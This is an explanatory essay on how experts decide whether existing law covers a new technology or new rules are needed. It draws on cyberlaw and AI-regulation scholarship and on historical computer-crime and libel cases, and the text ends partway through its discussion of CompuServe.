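# How Experts Decide That a New Technology Needs New Rules

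## What it means to say that existing rules suffice

Technology governance is the work of deciding what people may do with an invention and who answers for the harm it causes. Since the first railways, people doing this work have repeatedly asked whether existing law covers a new technology or lawmakers need to write new rules. The lawyers, scientists, officials, diplomats and advocates who work on the rules for a technology make up its governance community. Experts in each of the communities for nuclear energy, biotechnology, the internet, new weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about whether existing law was enough.

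Existing rules are the statutes, treaties, case law, regulations and agency powers already in force when a technology appears. A new rule is a new statute, treaty, regulation or agency power. Amending a statute therefore makes a new rule, while a judge who interprets an old statute to cover a new machine only reinterprets an existing rule. New rules can be looser than the old ones. In the 1990s the US Congress limited the liability of online services for libellous or copyright-infringing material their users posted, and *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) credits those statutes with clearing the way for today's internet companies.

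### Four premises in one claim

The claim that existing rules suffice is often true. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses retells a joke by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he had found no law of churns. Churns don't need their own law, and cars with electric windows don't need a separate traffic code, as Bennett Moses points out in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007). In 2001, a Massachusetts court decided with little trouble that typing one's name under an email can count as signing it, because earlier courts had treated telegrams the same way.

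But "suffice" promises more than "apply". The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, argues in comments to regulators that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI, because agencies enforce the laws on deception, discrimination and unsafe products whether or not an algorithm was involved. The same comments ask the federal government to audit its regulations for places where they assume a human at the controls. So even a firm supporter of existing law accepts that a rule can apply to a technology and still fit it badly. Spelled out, the claim has four premises:

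- Application: some rule already in force applies to the conduct.
- Purpose: the rule, as it applies, still achieves its aim.
- Enforcement: some body has the authority, the information and the skill to enforce it.
- Timing: the rule takes effect before the harm has grown too large or too permanent to put right.

Existing rules suffice only if all four conditions hold. A coverage gap exists when no rule applies or nobody can tell whether one does. A purpose gap exists when a rule applies but catches too little, too much or the wrong thing. An institutional gap exists when a rule applies but no body can enforce it. A timing failure is usually a kind of purpose gap, though one worth watching separately, because the only rules that apply are after-the-fact rules, such as liability and prosecution, when the aim called for before-the-fact rules, such as licensing and testing.

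Suppose a neighbour flies a camera drone over someone's garden every afternoon. In US law, trespass usually includes causing a thing to enter another person's land, which may or may not cover flying a drone above it. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Causby* (1946) that landowners have rights in the air over their land up to a certain height, but Crootof and Ard report that courts have given no clear answer about how high those rights reach against drones. This is a milder kind of coverage gap, since an existing rule may well apply, though nobody can be sure.

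Suppose a court gives the householder rights over the first hundred metres of air above their land. The rule now plainly applies to drones, but it has a purpose gap in both directions. The householder objects to the camera, and a drone with a good lens can film the garden just as well from 110 metres, while a parcel drone that has no camera and bothers nobody becomes a trespasser if it crosses at eighty metres. The rule is also hard to enforce, because the householder can sue only a pilot whose name they know, and a judge ruling on the trespass cannot order every drone in the country to broadcast its owner's identity. A lawsuit also comes after the flights, and though damages may be fair compensation for a broken greenhouse, they do little about a video that is already online. A registration scheme would act sooner, but it would require paperwork from every harmless hobbyist.

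Now suppose the drone lands on the lawn while the neighbour stands at the fence with the controller. Trespass law applies and prohibits what it was meant to prohibit, the person responsible is in plain view, and a court can order him to stop. This is a breach, meaning a violation of an adequate rule. It calls for enforcement, and a special statute on drone landings would add nothing.

### Two classifications and how they fit

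Bennett Moses found that the reasons people give for changing the law after a technological change fall into the same four groups, whatever the technology. Railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the two examples she favours, are a good test of this because they have little in common technically.

Sometimes people want special laws because new conduct brings dangers or benefits that nobody had reason to legislate about before. Railways injured workers and bystanders, for example, and Congress passed a statute on safety appliances in 1893. In other cases, it is uncertain how existing law applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos in *Davis v. Davis*, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave them to the wife, an appeal court ordered joint control, and the state's Supreme Court held that they were neither persons nor property and weighed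 the two parties' interests. An existing rule can also be clear but cover too much or too little for its purpose. At least one court had held that a woman who used donor sperm in assisted reproduction had committed adultery, while in most jurisdictions a person who "stole" an embryo faced no criminal penalty. Finally, a rule can become obsolete because it rests on a premise that is no longer true. Property law presumed that a right to cross someone's land was personal to its holder unless the holder owned land nearby, which made little sense once the holder was a railway company.

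Drafters could not have avoided all of this by taking more care. The textbook example is a rule that says "no vehicles in the park". A thoughtful drafter can define "vehicle" to settle whether the rule covers roller skates or toy cars, but cannot do the same for a machine that nobody has imagined. Bennett Moses illustrates this with two hypothetical cars. The rule would needlessly ban a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but it would not cover a noisy "hover car" that flies above the park.

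Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about what the law is, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers binds an autonomous car. Normative uncertainty is about what the law should be. If the limit exists because humans react slowly, it may no longer serve a purpose for an autonomous car, but it still does if it exists to save fuel. Institutional uncertainty is about who should decide. A court can extend the speed limit but cannot write a new traffic code. A legislature can write one but lacks an agency's expertise, and an agency that knows road safety may know little about robots.

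| Gap | Bennett Moses | Crootof and Ard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Uncertainty; some cases of the need for special laws | Application uncertainty |
| Purpose gap | Over- and under-inclusiveness; obsolescence | Normative uncertainty |
| Institutional gap | No heading of its own; new specialist agencies appear under special laws | Institutional uncertainty |

Uncertainties and gaps do not always match. An uncertainty is a question, and once a court answers it well, no gap remains. Crootof and Ard also classify weak enforcement as normative uncertainty. They call the law under-inclusive when criminals move to encrypted messaging and the police can no longer follow them. The rule itself is adequate and the police lack information, so "institutional gap" seems a better name.

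Under-inclusion is also a borderline case. One can say that no rule applies to the hover car, or that the park rule covers too little. The same thing happens with real law. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts on how the laws of war govern cyber operations concluded that data is not an "object" because nobody can see or touch it. On that reading, an attack that destroys a local bank branch is unlawful, but one that destroys the bank's data may be lawful. One can call this a coverage gap for data or a purpose gap in the rule that protects civilian objects, but the label matters little because the remedy is the same.

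The choice between "gap" and "overlap" matters more, because it affects who is asked to solve the problem. If a legal system has one code for houses and another for boats, a houseboat could be described as a gap or an overlap. An advocate who calls it an overlap invites a judge to say which code governs, while one who calls it a gap invites the legislature to write a houseboat code. Crootof and Ard warn that people choose the description that favours the outcome they want. They add that experts often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. For example, one may ask whether Uber drivers are employees while another asks whether treating them as employees leads to fair results. Much of the disagreement over whether existing rules suffice is like this, with one side arguing that the rules apply and the other that applying them would not serve their purpose.

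### From the diagnosis to the remedy

Officials can respond to a new technology in five ways: enforce the existing rule, reinterpret it, amend it, pass a new law, or create a new body. Only the last three make new rules, and they require lawmaking power, so a judge or an agency lawyer is limited to the first two.

A breach of an existing rule calls for enforcement. Reinterpreting a rule can often close a coverage gap, as with the typed signature, but only as far as the rule's wording allows. The American rules on which documents a party to a lawsuit must hand over listed papers, photographs and "tangible things". By 1970 the rule-makers thought it safer to add computer data by name than to leave judges to decide whether the list covered it. Sometimes the wording leaves no room for reinterpretation. The drafters of the US Audio Home Recording Act left out recordings on computer hard drives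 because nobody expected people to listen to music on a computer. MP3 players copied music from those drives, so the Act did not cover them, and within six years they had made it ineffective.

Institutional gaps are harder to fix because rewording a rule does not close them. In the 1880s Congress wanted to stop American railways from charging unfair rates. It considered a rule that courts would enforce case by case, but doubted that generalist judges knew enough economics or could act fast enough, so in 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. AI governance has such gaps today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eleven jurisdictions with bodies that evaluate AI, but almost no legal connection to those bodies' findings. In most of these jurisdictions, the discovery of a dangerous model has no legal consequence.

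Evidence of "gaps" in the rules sometimes includes breaches of existing rules. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) measured 480 AI incidents against several frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and its data protection regulation, and presented the failures to comply as governance gaps. If a company ignored a clear, sensible and enforceable duty, it committed a breach, and even 480 such breaches would not by themselves show that a new rule is needed. They might still suggest a need for one, because when breaches are common and penalties rare, it is reasonable to suspect that the enforcer lacks staff, powers or information. The study helps show where information is lacking, because it reports cases with insufficient public evidence separately from cases of non-compliance. When evidence is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the company did nothing or only published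 nothing.

### Counting the gaps in AI law

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Pushing the Boundaries of U.S. Regulation*, Gutierrez Gaviria (2022) identified fifty existing or expected gaps that AI causes in US regulation and sorted them with an adapted version of Bennett Moses's scheme. He drew them from 241 relevant articles, published between 1976 and February 2018, which he selected from 5,240 candidates found in four academic databases in the hard and social sciences.

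*Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, his short account published by Brookings, reports that uncertainty made up 21 of the fifty gaps, or 42 percent. One example is the dispute over which weapons count as autonomous under the US Defense Department's definition. Another 26 percent were problems of targeting, his word for over- and under-inclusiveness. Colorado's drunk-driving law appears to apply to a drunk passenger whose fully autonomous car malfunctions and kills someone. Obsolescence accounted for 20 percent, including a 1988 California rule that gives safe drivers an insurance discount, which serves no purpose if the car does the driving. Only six gaps, or 12 percent, were novel.

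Novel gaps are rare mostly because the category is narrow. It includes only behaviour that requires tailored government action, and modern law is so dense that almost any new conduct comes close to an existing rule. A gap near an existing rule belongs to one of the other three groups. His example of a novel gap is medical software that keeps learning from each patient, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot easily test in the randomised trials it has relied on for devices. Even here, he expects the agency to cope by adapting its standards. He therefore concludes that current US policy is relatively well suited to AI.

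The count shows only that scholars who looked for problems mostly found old rules that had become unclear or ill-fitting. This is a real argument against the claim that AI operates outside the law, but it does not show that 88 percent of the gaps need no new rules. If California rewrites its insurance discount, it makes a new rule, yet Brookings' summary classes such changes as "adapting" old ones. The count also gives every gap the same weight, whether it concerns an insurance discount or an autonomous weapon. It includes only gaps that academics had written about by early 2018, years before general-purpose chatbots reached the public. Gutierrez Gaviria acknowledged that future AI might produce different results.

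*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), a later tally by ITIF, a Washington think tank that worries about rules stifling innovation, similarly concluded that a few of 28 concerns about AI need AI-specific regulation and most do not. Concerns in the second group may still need new rules, such as a privacy statute that never mentions AI. Other counts err by understating what existing rules cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI and found comparatively little on finance and healthcare, two sectors that experts rate as highly vulnerable. The study acknowledges that its dataset leaves out general laws that may already govern AI without naming it, so the shortage of AI-specific documents on finance is weak evidence that banks are free to use AI as they like.

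A deeper objection to counting gaps is that the count can hide a cause they share. If twenty gaps all arise because nobody can assign blame for what an autonomous system does, a list of twenty small repairs understates the work needed. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) compares problem-by-problem regulation to whack-a-mole, because it treats symptoms and leaves the cause alone. In 2019 Virginia banned deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI) in non-consensual pornography, and California and China followed with bans aimed at specific problems, while fake text and the wider weakness of digital media got less attention. Crootof and Ard would not conclude from a shared cause that AI is legally exceptional, since in their view every technology raises the same familiar kinds of uncertainty. Both points can be right, because a familiar kind of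 problem can still affect many areas of law at once.

### The Collingridge dilemma

These counts give little guidance on timing, a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee how it will affect society. By the time the harm shows, the economy and daily life often depend on the technology so heavily that regulators can hardly control it.

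New rules can come too early or too late. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole treaty regimes for weather modification, a technology that never materialised. If states had built those regimes, they would have wasted scarce diplomatic effort. By contrast, manufacturers sold internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites for years without any cybersecurity rules. The weaknesses are now well known, but few owners will pay to replace the equipment.

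The dilemma does not explain every late rule, though. Scientists recognised the health risks of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists fended off regulation for more than fifty years, and the public lacked the power to act on what was known. Regulators can also counter the tendency that the dilemma describes. A moratorium, or a duty on developers to report what they find, gives officials more time to learn while the design can still be changed. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) accordingly treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of seven design factors for lawmakers, alongside the question of whether regulation is the right tool at all.

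### Who has to prove the case

Lawmakers cannot wait for complete knowledge, so they must rely on a presumption when deciding whether to act. Under what Crootof and Ard call the permissive approach, they add no rule until someone identifies a specific harm that is likely and serious enough to justify one. This puts the burden of proof on the people who expect to be harmed. Under the precautionary approach, lawmakers restrict the technology first, and anyone who wants the restriction lifted must make the case. American drug law follows this second approach by requiring a company to produce evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it.

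Crootof and Ard argue that cost-benefit analysis is not a neutral way to decide, because it takes time and something has to govern the technology in the meantime. Leaving the technology unregulated until the study is finished is, they say, the permissive approach. Their argument is a good one, and it also applies to banning the technology until the study is finished, which is equally a choice.

The two presumptions also differ in how likely mistakes are to be corrected. If regulators wrongly restrict a safe product, its makers have a financial reason to produce evidence that it is safe. If regulators wrongly leave a harmful product alone, the harm is often spread across many scattered people, each only a little worse off, who organise badly. This is an argument for precaution where harm would be widespread, but the people who lose most from an unnecessary restriction may be just as scattered.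 Patients who die waiting for a cancer drug do not lobby, and the FDA's caution about irradiating food may have led to deaths from bacterial infections that irradiation would have prevented.

People who say that existing rules suffice are often taking the permissive side, but an existing rule can also be used in a precautionary way. For example, a military lawyer might read the old ban on indiscriminate weapons as forbidding an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. New rules can also be permissive, as when Congress passed statutes to shield online services. The effect of relying on existing rules depends on which rules someone has in mind, since the law on new drugs requires the developer to prove safety before the first sale, while negligence law requires the injured person to prove carelessness afterwards.

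## The argument that a technology is different in kind

People who want new rules for a technology often argue that it is different in kind from anything lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the old ones. This shows that existing rules fall short only if three things are true:

- The technology has a property that the authors of the old rules did not foresee.
- The categories in those rules work only while that property is absent.
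- Courts and agencies cannot repair the mismatch by interpretation.

The US Audio Home Recording Act excluded recordings on hard drives, so it met all three conditions once people began to keep music on computers. But nearly every invention has some property that nobody foresaw, so the dispute is usually about whether the old categories depended on that property being absent and whether a court could fix the problem. Lawyers argued over these two questions in the 1990s, when the internet was new, and later events allow a fair test of their claims.

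### Cyberspace as a separate place

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that the internet had broken the connection between law and territory. A message reaches another continent about as quickly and cheaply as the next street, and an internet address doesn't reliably show where a machine is. For example, a server whose name ends in ".uk" may be outside the United Kingdom.

"Law and Borders", a 1996 paper by David Johnson and David Post, gives four reasons why territory had mattered to law. A government can control what happens inside its borders. The effects of an act fall mostly on people nearby. Those people therefore have the best claim to make the rules. Finally, a traveller who crosses a border knows that different rules now apply. None of this seemed true of a website. Officials could not stop electrons at the border, a site in Brazil affected Brazilians no more than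 a site in Belgium did, and a reader who opened a site did not know whose law applied.

Johnson and Post also argued that courts could not just extend territorial law to the internet. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites because Minnesotans could open them. By the same reasoning, Singapore and Iraq would have authority over American sites, and every website would be subject to every country's law. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, bounded by screens and passwords, where users and system operators would make the rules. Governments would defer to those rules, as they do to the internal rules of churches and stock exchanges, unless vital interests of outsiders were at stake. They predicted that attempts to control data at national borders would probably fail, at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade.

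Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, took nearly the opposite view in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. He told a conference of internet lawyers that their subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". He argued that a student who read only cases about horses would understand the law on kicks and sales less well than one who took ordinary courses on injuries and contracts. He also doubted that lawyers could identify the internet's important properties, since whatever he knew about computers would be out of date in five years, "if not five months". Cheaper copying might tempt more people to infringe copyright, and so justify more prosecutors, but in his view "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance".

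His best evidence was the photocopier. American courts still disagreed about when a researcher could photocopy journal articles, and the Supreme Court had split four to four on a case about it. If copyright law was this unclear for a machine everyone understood, the internet had not caused the problem, and a special internet statute would not fix it.

Easterbrook wanted some new rules, although his horse comparison sounds like a defence of existing ones. He was willing to amend the Copyright Act wherever the internet had made authors' rights unclear. He also wanted property rights in domain names, because anyone could register clinton96.org and publish a satire of the president's campaign there. He opposed officials trying to design the right outcome for a technology they did not understand, and favoured clear rights that people could trade.

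### Goldsmith on territory and Lessig on code

In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Goldsmith argued that law did not depend on clear borders, an idea courts had given up decades before the web. The Supreme Court had applied US competition law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because it had substantial effects in the United States. A New York court had applied the state's own injury law to a car crash in Canada. Lawyers already had a body of rules, called conflict of laws, for events that several countries could legitimately regulate.

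Goldsmith also thought the fear of answering to every country at once was exaggerated. A country can claim authority over the whole world, but it can generally enforce its law only against people who are present or own property within its borders, whose home courts will honour its judgments, or whom it can extradite. If a foreign website is out of reach, the government can still pressure the local users and internet providers who connect to it. Some people will get around the rule, but it may still make the conduct difficult or risky enough that fewer people engage in it.

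Both sides cited the CompuServe case. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Doubters of national regulation cited this as an example of one country making rules for the world. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave its German users blocking software and began to look for a way to filter only in Germany. The German parliament later passed a law that made access providers liable if they knew of illegal content and failed to use reasonable technical means to block it. Goldsmith expected filtering by country to become cheaper until a website, like a newspaper publisher, could choose where to distribute its content and would be liable for harm there.

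Germany passed a new statute, so the episode does not show that existing rules were enough, and Goldsmith did not claim they were. He argued that governments could legitimately and effectively regulate the internet, and he expected it to bring changes in regulation, as the telegraph and radio had.

Another weak point in the case for novelty is that it treats the new property as permanent, as Lessig (1999) pointed out in *The Law of the Horse*. He distinguished four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. On the internet, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what users can do.

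Lessig's example was pornography. In a shop, a child cannot easily pass for an adult, so a law against sales to minors works without much effort by the seller. A website in 1999 could not tell whether a visitor was a child. The old rule had relied on an unstated fact about physical space, so the internet did undermine it. But whether a website can recognise a child depends on how people design browsers and networks, and a government can require a different design. Lessig suggested a browser that would signal that its user was a minor and keep other personal details private, which would let lawmakers keep the old rule.

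Lessig saw risks in regulating through code. An identity certificate that recorded citizenship as well as age would allow far more regulation than the original problem called for. Users also tend to mistake the limits of software for facts of nature, so a government that regulates this way can escape blame for its choices.

Lessig also disagreed with Easterbrook, arguing that code can upset a legal balance even if nobody changes the law. Easterbrook had hoped that each computer file would carry its own copying terms, which programs would read and apply automatically. But the American doctrine of fair use permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent, and a digital lock can block that copying too. In 1998 Congress made this mismatch between code and law worse by passing a statute against circumventing such locks. As Lessig read it, the statute punished even people who broke a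 lock only to make a fair use.

### How the predictions turned out

The prediction that territorial control would prove futile has held up worst. Balkin recalled in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that by 1999 it was already clearer that states could control features of internet traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had seemed. CompuServe could not cut off one country without cutting off the world, but thirty years later the small platform Bluesky could cut off a single American state. It left Mississippi in response to a 2024 law that requires social-media platforms to verify their users' ages, as Dickinson reported in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

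Johnson and Post were closer to right about overlapping laws. In a dispute over the name Zippo, an American court held that an "interactive" website could expose its owner to a lawsuit in another state, while a "passive" one that only displayed information could not. Some courts followed this rule and others drew the line elsewhere. When a French court ruled against Yahoo over Nazi memorabilia for sale on its site, American appeal judges disagreed about what to do with the judgment. Goldsmith could fairly answer that such conflicts are not new, since businesses face them whenever they trade across borders, but that does not resolve them.

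Easterbrook was right that most online conduct fits existing categories, since people commit libel, break contracts and sell fraudulent securities on the internet much as they do by post. His advice that lawmakers should do "by and large, nothing" looks weaker, because the liability shields that helped today's platforms grow were new rules written for the internet.

Lessig's account has held up best. Mississippi's age law requires platforms to change their code, much as he described, but small platforms found it hard or impossible to comply, a problem he said less about. He also doubted that businesses would protect privacy voluntarily when they profited from tracking people. The EU had already adopted a binding data protection directive in 1995, and it replaced that with a stricter regulation in 2016.

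### From the internet to robots

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) applied the argument to robots, which he thought differed from the internet in three ways. Robots turn data into physical force, so a software fault can injure someone. They behave in ways that nobody anticipated, which he called emergence. People also respond to them as if they were alive. In Iraq, a soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot.

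Emergence poses the clearest legal problem. In negligence law, people are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen. If a machine behaves in a way that its designer, owner and programmer did not expect, the person it injures may have nobody to hold responsible. Negligence law does seem to depend on machines being more predictable than this, but courts may be able to solve the problem. Balkin noted that strict liability, which does not require fault, is a traditional solution, though he worried that it might stifle innovation and suit criminal law badly. Calo doubted that it would go far enough, because even strict liability usually requires that somebody could have foreseen the injury.

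Calo defined a technology as exceptional when its spread requires systematic change to laws or legal institutions to preserve or rebalance established values. Railways, for example, helped to make negligence the standard measure of liability for accidents, and radio led Congress to create a Federal Radio Commission. Dozens of American states already had laws about robots of some kind, but he did not think that was enough to make robotics exceptional.

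Classifying a technology as exceptional because the law had to change is useful for sorting past cases. But it is a poor argument for future rules, because it assumes that the law has to change, which is what the argument is supposed to show. Systematic change also does not always mean new rules. For example, judges largely developed negligence law case by case.

Balkin mainly objected that technologies have no fixed essence for lawmakers to respond to. In 1991 an observer might have said the internet was essentially a way to cross borders, send data cheaply and hide one's identity. By 1999 people worried about filtering and surveillance, and by 2008 they were excited about crowds of volunteers who wrote software and encyclopedias. Even a robot's ability to injure people stands out to lawyers partly because American judges had already limited liability for purely financial losses caused by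 digital technology, and Congress had shielded online services. Balkin expected the boundary between robots and other AI systems to blur, and the chatbots and software agents at the centre of today's debates have no bodies, though they still do things their makers did not anticipate.

Crootof and Ard likewise argue that no technology is exceptional in itself, because how much a feature matters depends on the rule. Wagons and cars both have four wheels, which may matter for a rule about axles but not for one about speed.

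Ride-hailing shows how a technology can be new without creating a gap in the law. The drafters of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 did not foresee that passengers would summon strangers' cars with a phone. In 2017 the Equal Rights Center, an advocacy group, sued Uber, arguing that the Act applied to its service and that the service was inaccessible to wheelchair users. Crootof and Ard regard Uber as a transport service despite its novelty. If they are right, the app makes no difference to the Act's purpose, because a wheelchair user who cannot board the car is equally stranded whether a dispatcher or an algorithm sent it. The same app might still expose a gap in employment law if its drivers count as neither employees nor independent contractors, so one has to check the technology against each rule separately.

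### How the choice of analogy decides the answer

Lawyers usually judge whether a technology is different in kind by analogy, and the choice of analogy can settle the matter before anyone looks at evidence. The American company Aereo rented customers small antennas that picked up broadcast television and sent it to their devices over the internet. Its lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier courts had found lawful. In 2014 the Supreme Court's majority compared it to cable television, which meant that Aereo was infringing copyright. The dissenting judges compared it to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card, which suggested that the customers were responsible for any infringement. More engineering data about the antennas would not have settled which comparison to use.

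How people frame the question matters as much as the analogy they pick. Crootof and Ard observe that someone who asks which familiar thing a technology most resembles will choose an existing rule. Someone who asks whether it resembles any familiar thing closely enough, and lists what each comparison leaves out, will probably conclude that it needs a new one. The analogies that scholars chose for the internet implied most of their conclusions. Johnson and Post compared it to a place, and places have borders and laws of their own. Goldsmith compared it to the telephone and the post, which governments already regulated across borders.

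A partial safeguard is to state the rule's purpose first and then ask which features of the technology bear on it, though this does not always produce agreement. In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a statute on seizing wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also covered a car. If the statute's purpose was to punish people for bringing in liquor, that purpose applied equally to cars, but the court held that the statute did not cover them. Judges who care most about wording and judges who care most about purpose can agree on every fact about cars and still disagree about this case.

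### The common-law case against special statutes

Dickinson, an American law professor, thinks that lawmakers are far too quick to treat technologies as exceptional. He defends the general rules of the common law, which judges develop case by case. People must pay for harm they wrongfully cause and keep their contracts, whatever machine they use, and "fraud is still fraud". He argues that judges can refine these principles after the facts are known, whereas legislators have to guess where a technology is heading. Large companies are also well placed to influence any special statute and may be the only ones that can afford to comply, and he gives Mississippi's age law as an example. Agencies then struggle to update their rules because the procedures have become so burdensome. He accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

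These are serious objections to hasty legislation. His historical examples are less persuasive, because many are forms of media, such as novels, magazines and comic books, whose critics feared for readers' morals and attention spans. They show that the public can panic over something harmless, but they are little help in judging a case like leaded petrol, where the danger was real and regulation came decades late.

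His account of the printing press also supports a different conclusion, that a purpose gap is a reason for a new rule only if the purpose deserves support. The English Crown already punished seditious writing, but by the time officials found a pamphlet, many copies were in circulation. It therefore began to license printers and require approval before publication. The Crown was right that its existing rules no longer achieved their aim, but that aim, suppressing criticism of the monarch, did not deserve support.

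The common law is also less steady than Dickinson's defence implies. Crootof and Ard describe how American injury law came to favour protecting industry over compensating victims, until judges responded to mass production in the 1960s by greatly expanding manufacturers' liability. This partly supports Dickinson, because courts made a large change without waiting for a special statute. But people injured before the change often had to bear their own losses, and judges could act only when somebody sued. Developing the law this way is tolerable when injuries are small enough to compensate and victims can identify who caused them.

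## Court cases in which existing law fell short

The most direct evidence of a gap in existing law comes when someone tries to use that law and fails. A court that throws out a charge settles whether that charge covers the conduct, which lawyers could otherwise argue about for years. British and American judges threw out two computer-crime prosecutions between 1987 and 1994, and the Philippine justice department dropped a third in 2000. All three countries passed new statutes.

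### Hacking charged as forgery

Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used their home computers to break into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. Subscribers logged in with a ten-digit number and a password, and the two men logged in with other people's. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on strangers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill.

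Britain had no statute against hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 made it a crime to make a "false instrument", which could be any device on which information was "recorded or stored" electronically. The Act covered tricking a machine as well as a person. But prosecutors had trouble identifying the false instrument, and the judge was the first to press them on it, at the end of their case. They eventually settled on the part of Prestel's computer that held the number and password while checking them.

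The jury convicted both men in 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions the next year. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing something means keeping it for an appreciable time so that it can be retrieved later, whereas Prestel held the password for a moment and then erased it. The Court of Appeal had also noticed that the machine the hackers had supposedly deceived was the same thing as the forged instrument. It called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed for them. The judges said that getting into a database by a trick was not a crime and that only Parliament could make it one.

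Parliament did so two years later. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended three offences in October 1989, and the Computer Misuse Act became law on 29 June 1990. It prohibited unauthorised access to computer material and unauthorised modification of it, and made unauthorised access a more serious offence when the person meant to commit a further crime.

### Free copying charged as fraud

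David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an online bulletin board where users could upload and download commercial software, including Excel and the game SimCity 2000. Prosecutors alleged that this cost the copyright owners more than a million dollars, but they did not allege that he made any money. Copyright infringement was a crime only if someone did it for "commercial advantage or private financial gain", so in April 1994 they charged him with conspiring to commit wire fraud, which required no profit.

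Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the charge that December in his *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss (United States vs. D. LaMacchia)* (1994). He relied on *Dowling v. United States* (1985), in which the Supreme Court had held that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not "stolen" goods. Congress had set the penalties for copyright infringement with care, and prosecutors could not use a general statute to bypass them. Stearns added that the government's reading would make criminals of the many people who copied a single program at home. He called LaMacchia's alleged conduct "heedlessly irresponsible" at best and suggested that Congress could change the law.

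Congress did so with the No Electronic Theft Act, which became law in December 1997. Under the act, copying or distributing works worth more than $1,000 in total within 180 days could be criminal infringement even without a profit motive.

LaMacchia's case is less clearly a coverage gap than Gold and Schifreen's. Copyright law applied to his bulletin board, and the software companies could have sued him. Congress had considered the profit requirement two years before the charge, when it extended felony penalties to software piracy, and the bill's Senate sponsor said that the copying had to be "undertaken to make money". The requirement made sense when distributing thousands of copies cost money, since few people would do it without making a profit. Once a student could do it for free on a university network, the requirement excluded the kind of large-scale copying that the criminal law was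 supposed to deter. The failed wire-fraud charge showed that prosecutors had no way around the requirement, but it could not show that Congress should drop it.

### The ILOVEYOU virus

On 4 May 2000, a virus with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread by email and overloaded company mail systems around the world. Estimates of the damage ran as high as $10 billion. Investigators traced it to a Manila apartment and to Onel de Guzman, a former computer student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. He said he might have released the virus by accident.

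The Philippines had no law against computer crime, so investigators turned to a 1998 statute on the fraudulent use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords. Before the end of the month, a senior justice official ruled that the statute did not apply, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*. Investigators charged de Guzman under it anyway on 29 June, and also charged him with theft. In August the justice department dismissed all the charges. It found that the statute did not cover hacking and that the evidence for theft was inadequate, according to CBS News in *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. A raid on the apartment had found 17 diskettes but no computer.

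By then the country had a new statute, *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000), which the president had approved on 14 June. It dealt mostly with electronic contracts and signatures, but one clause punished hacking and spreading viruses with six months to three years in prison. The clause could not apply to what de Guzman had done in May, before the law was approved.

The United States already had a computer-crime statute in November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) onto the network that preceded the internet. A court convicted him under that statute and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The comparison suggests that the absence of such a law mattered in Manila, though even with one, de Guzman might have escaped conviction for lack of evidence.

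### CompuServe and Prodigy

In two American libel cases from the same period, nobody doubted that existing law applied. People complained about what it did.

CompuServe carried an electronic newsletter called Rumorville, and a competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in it. The federal court in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991) compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand. Libel law had long treated such distributors more leniently than publishers, because a bookseller cannot read every book in the shop. CompuServe would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the libel, according to the Internet Library summary of the case. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did.

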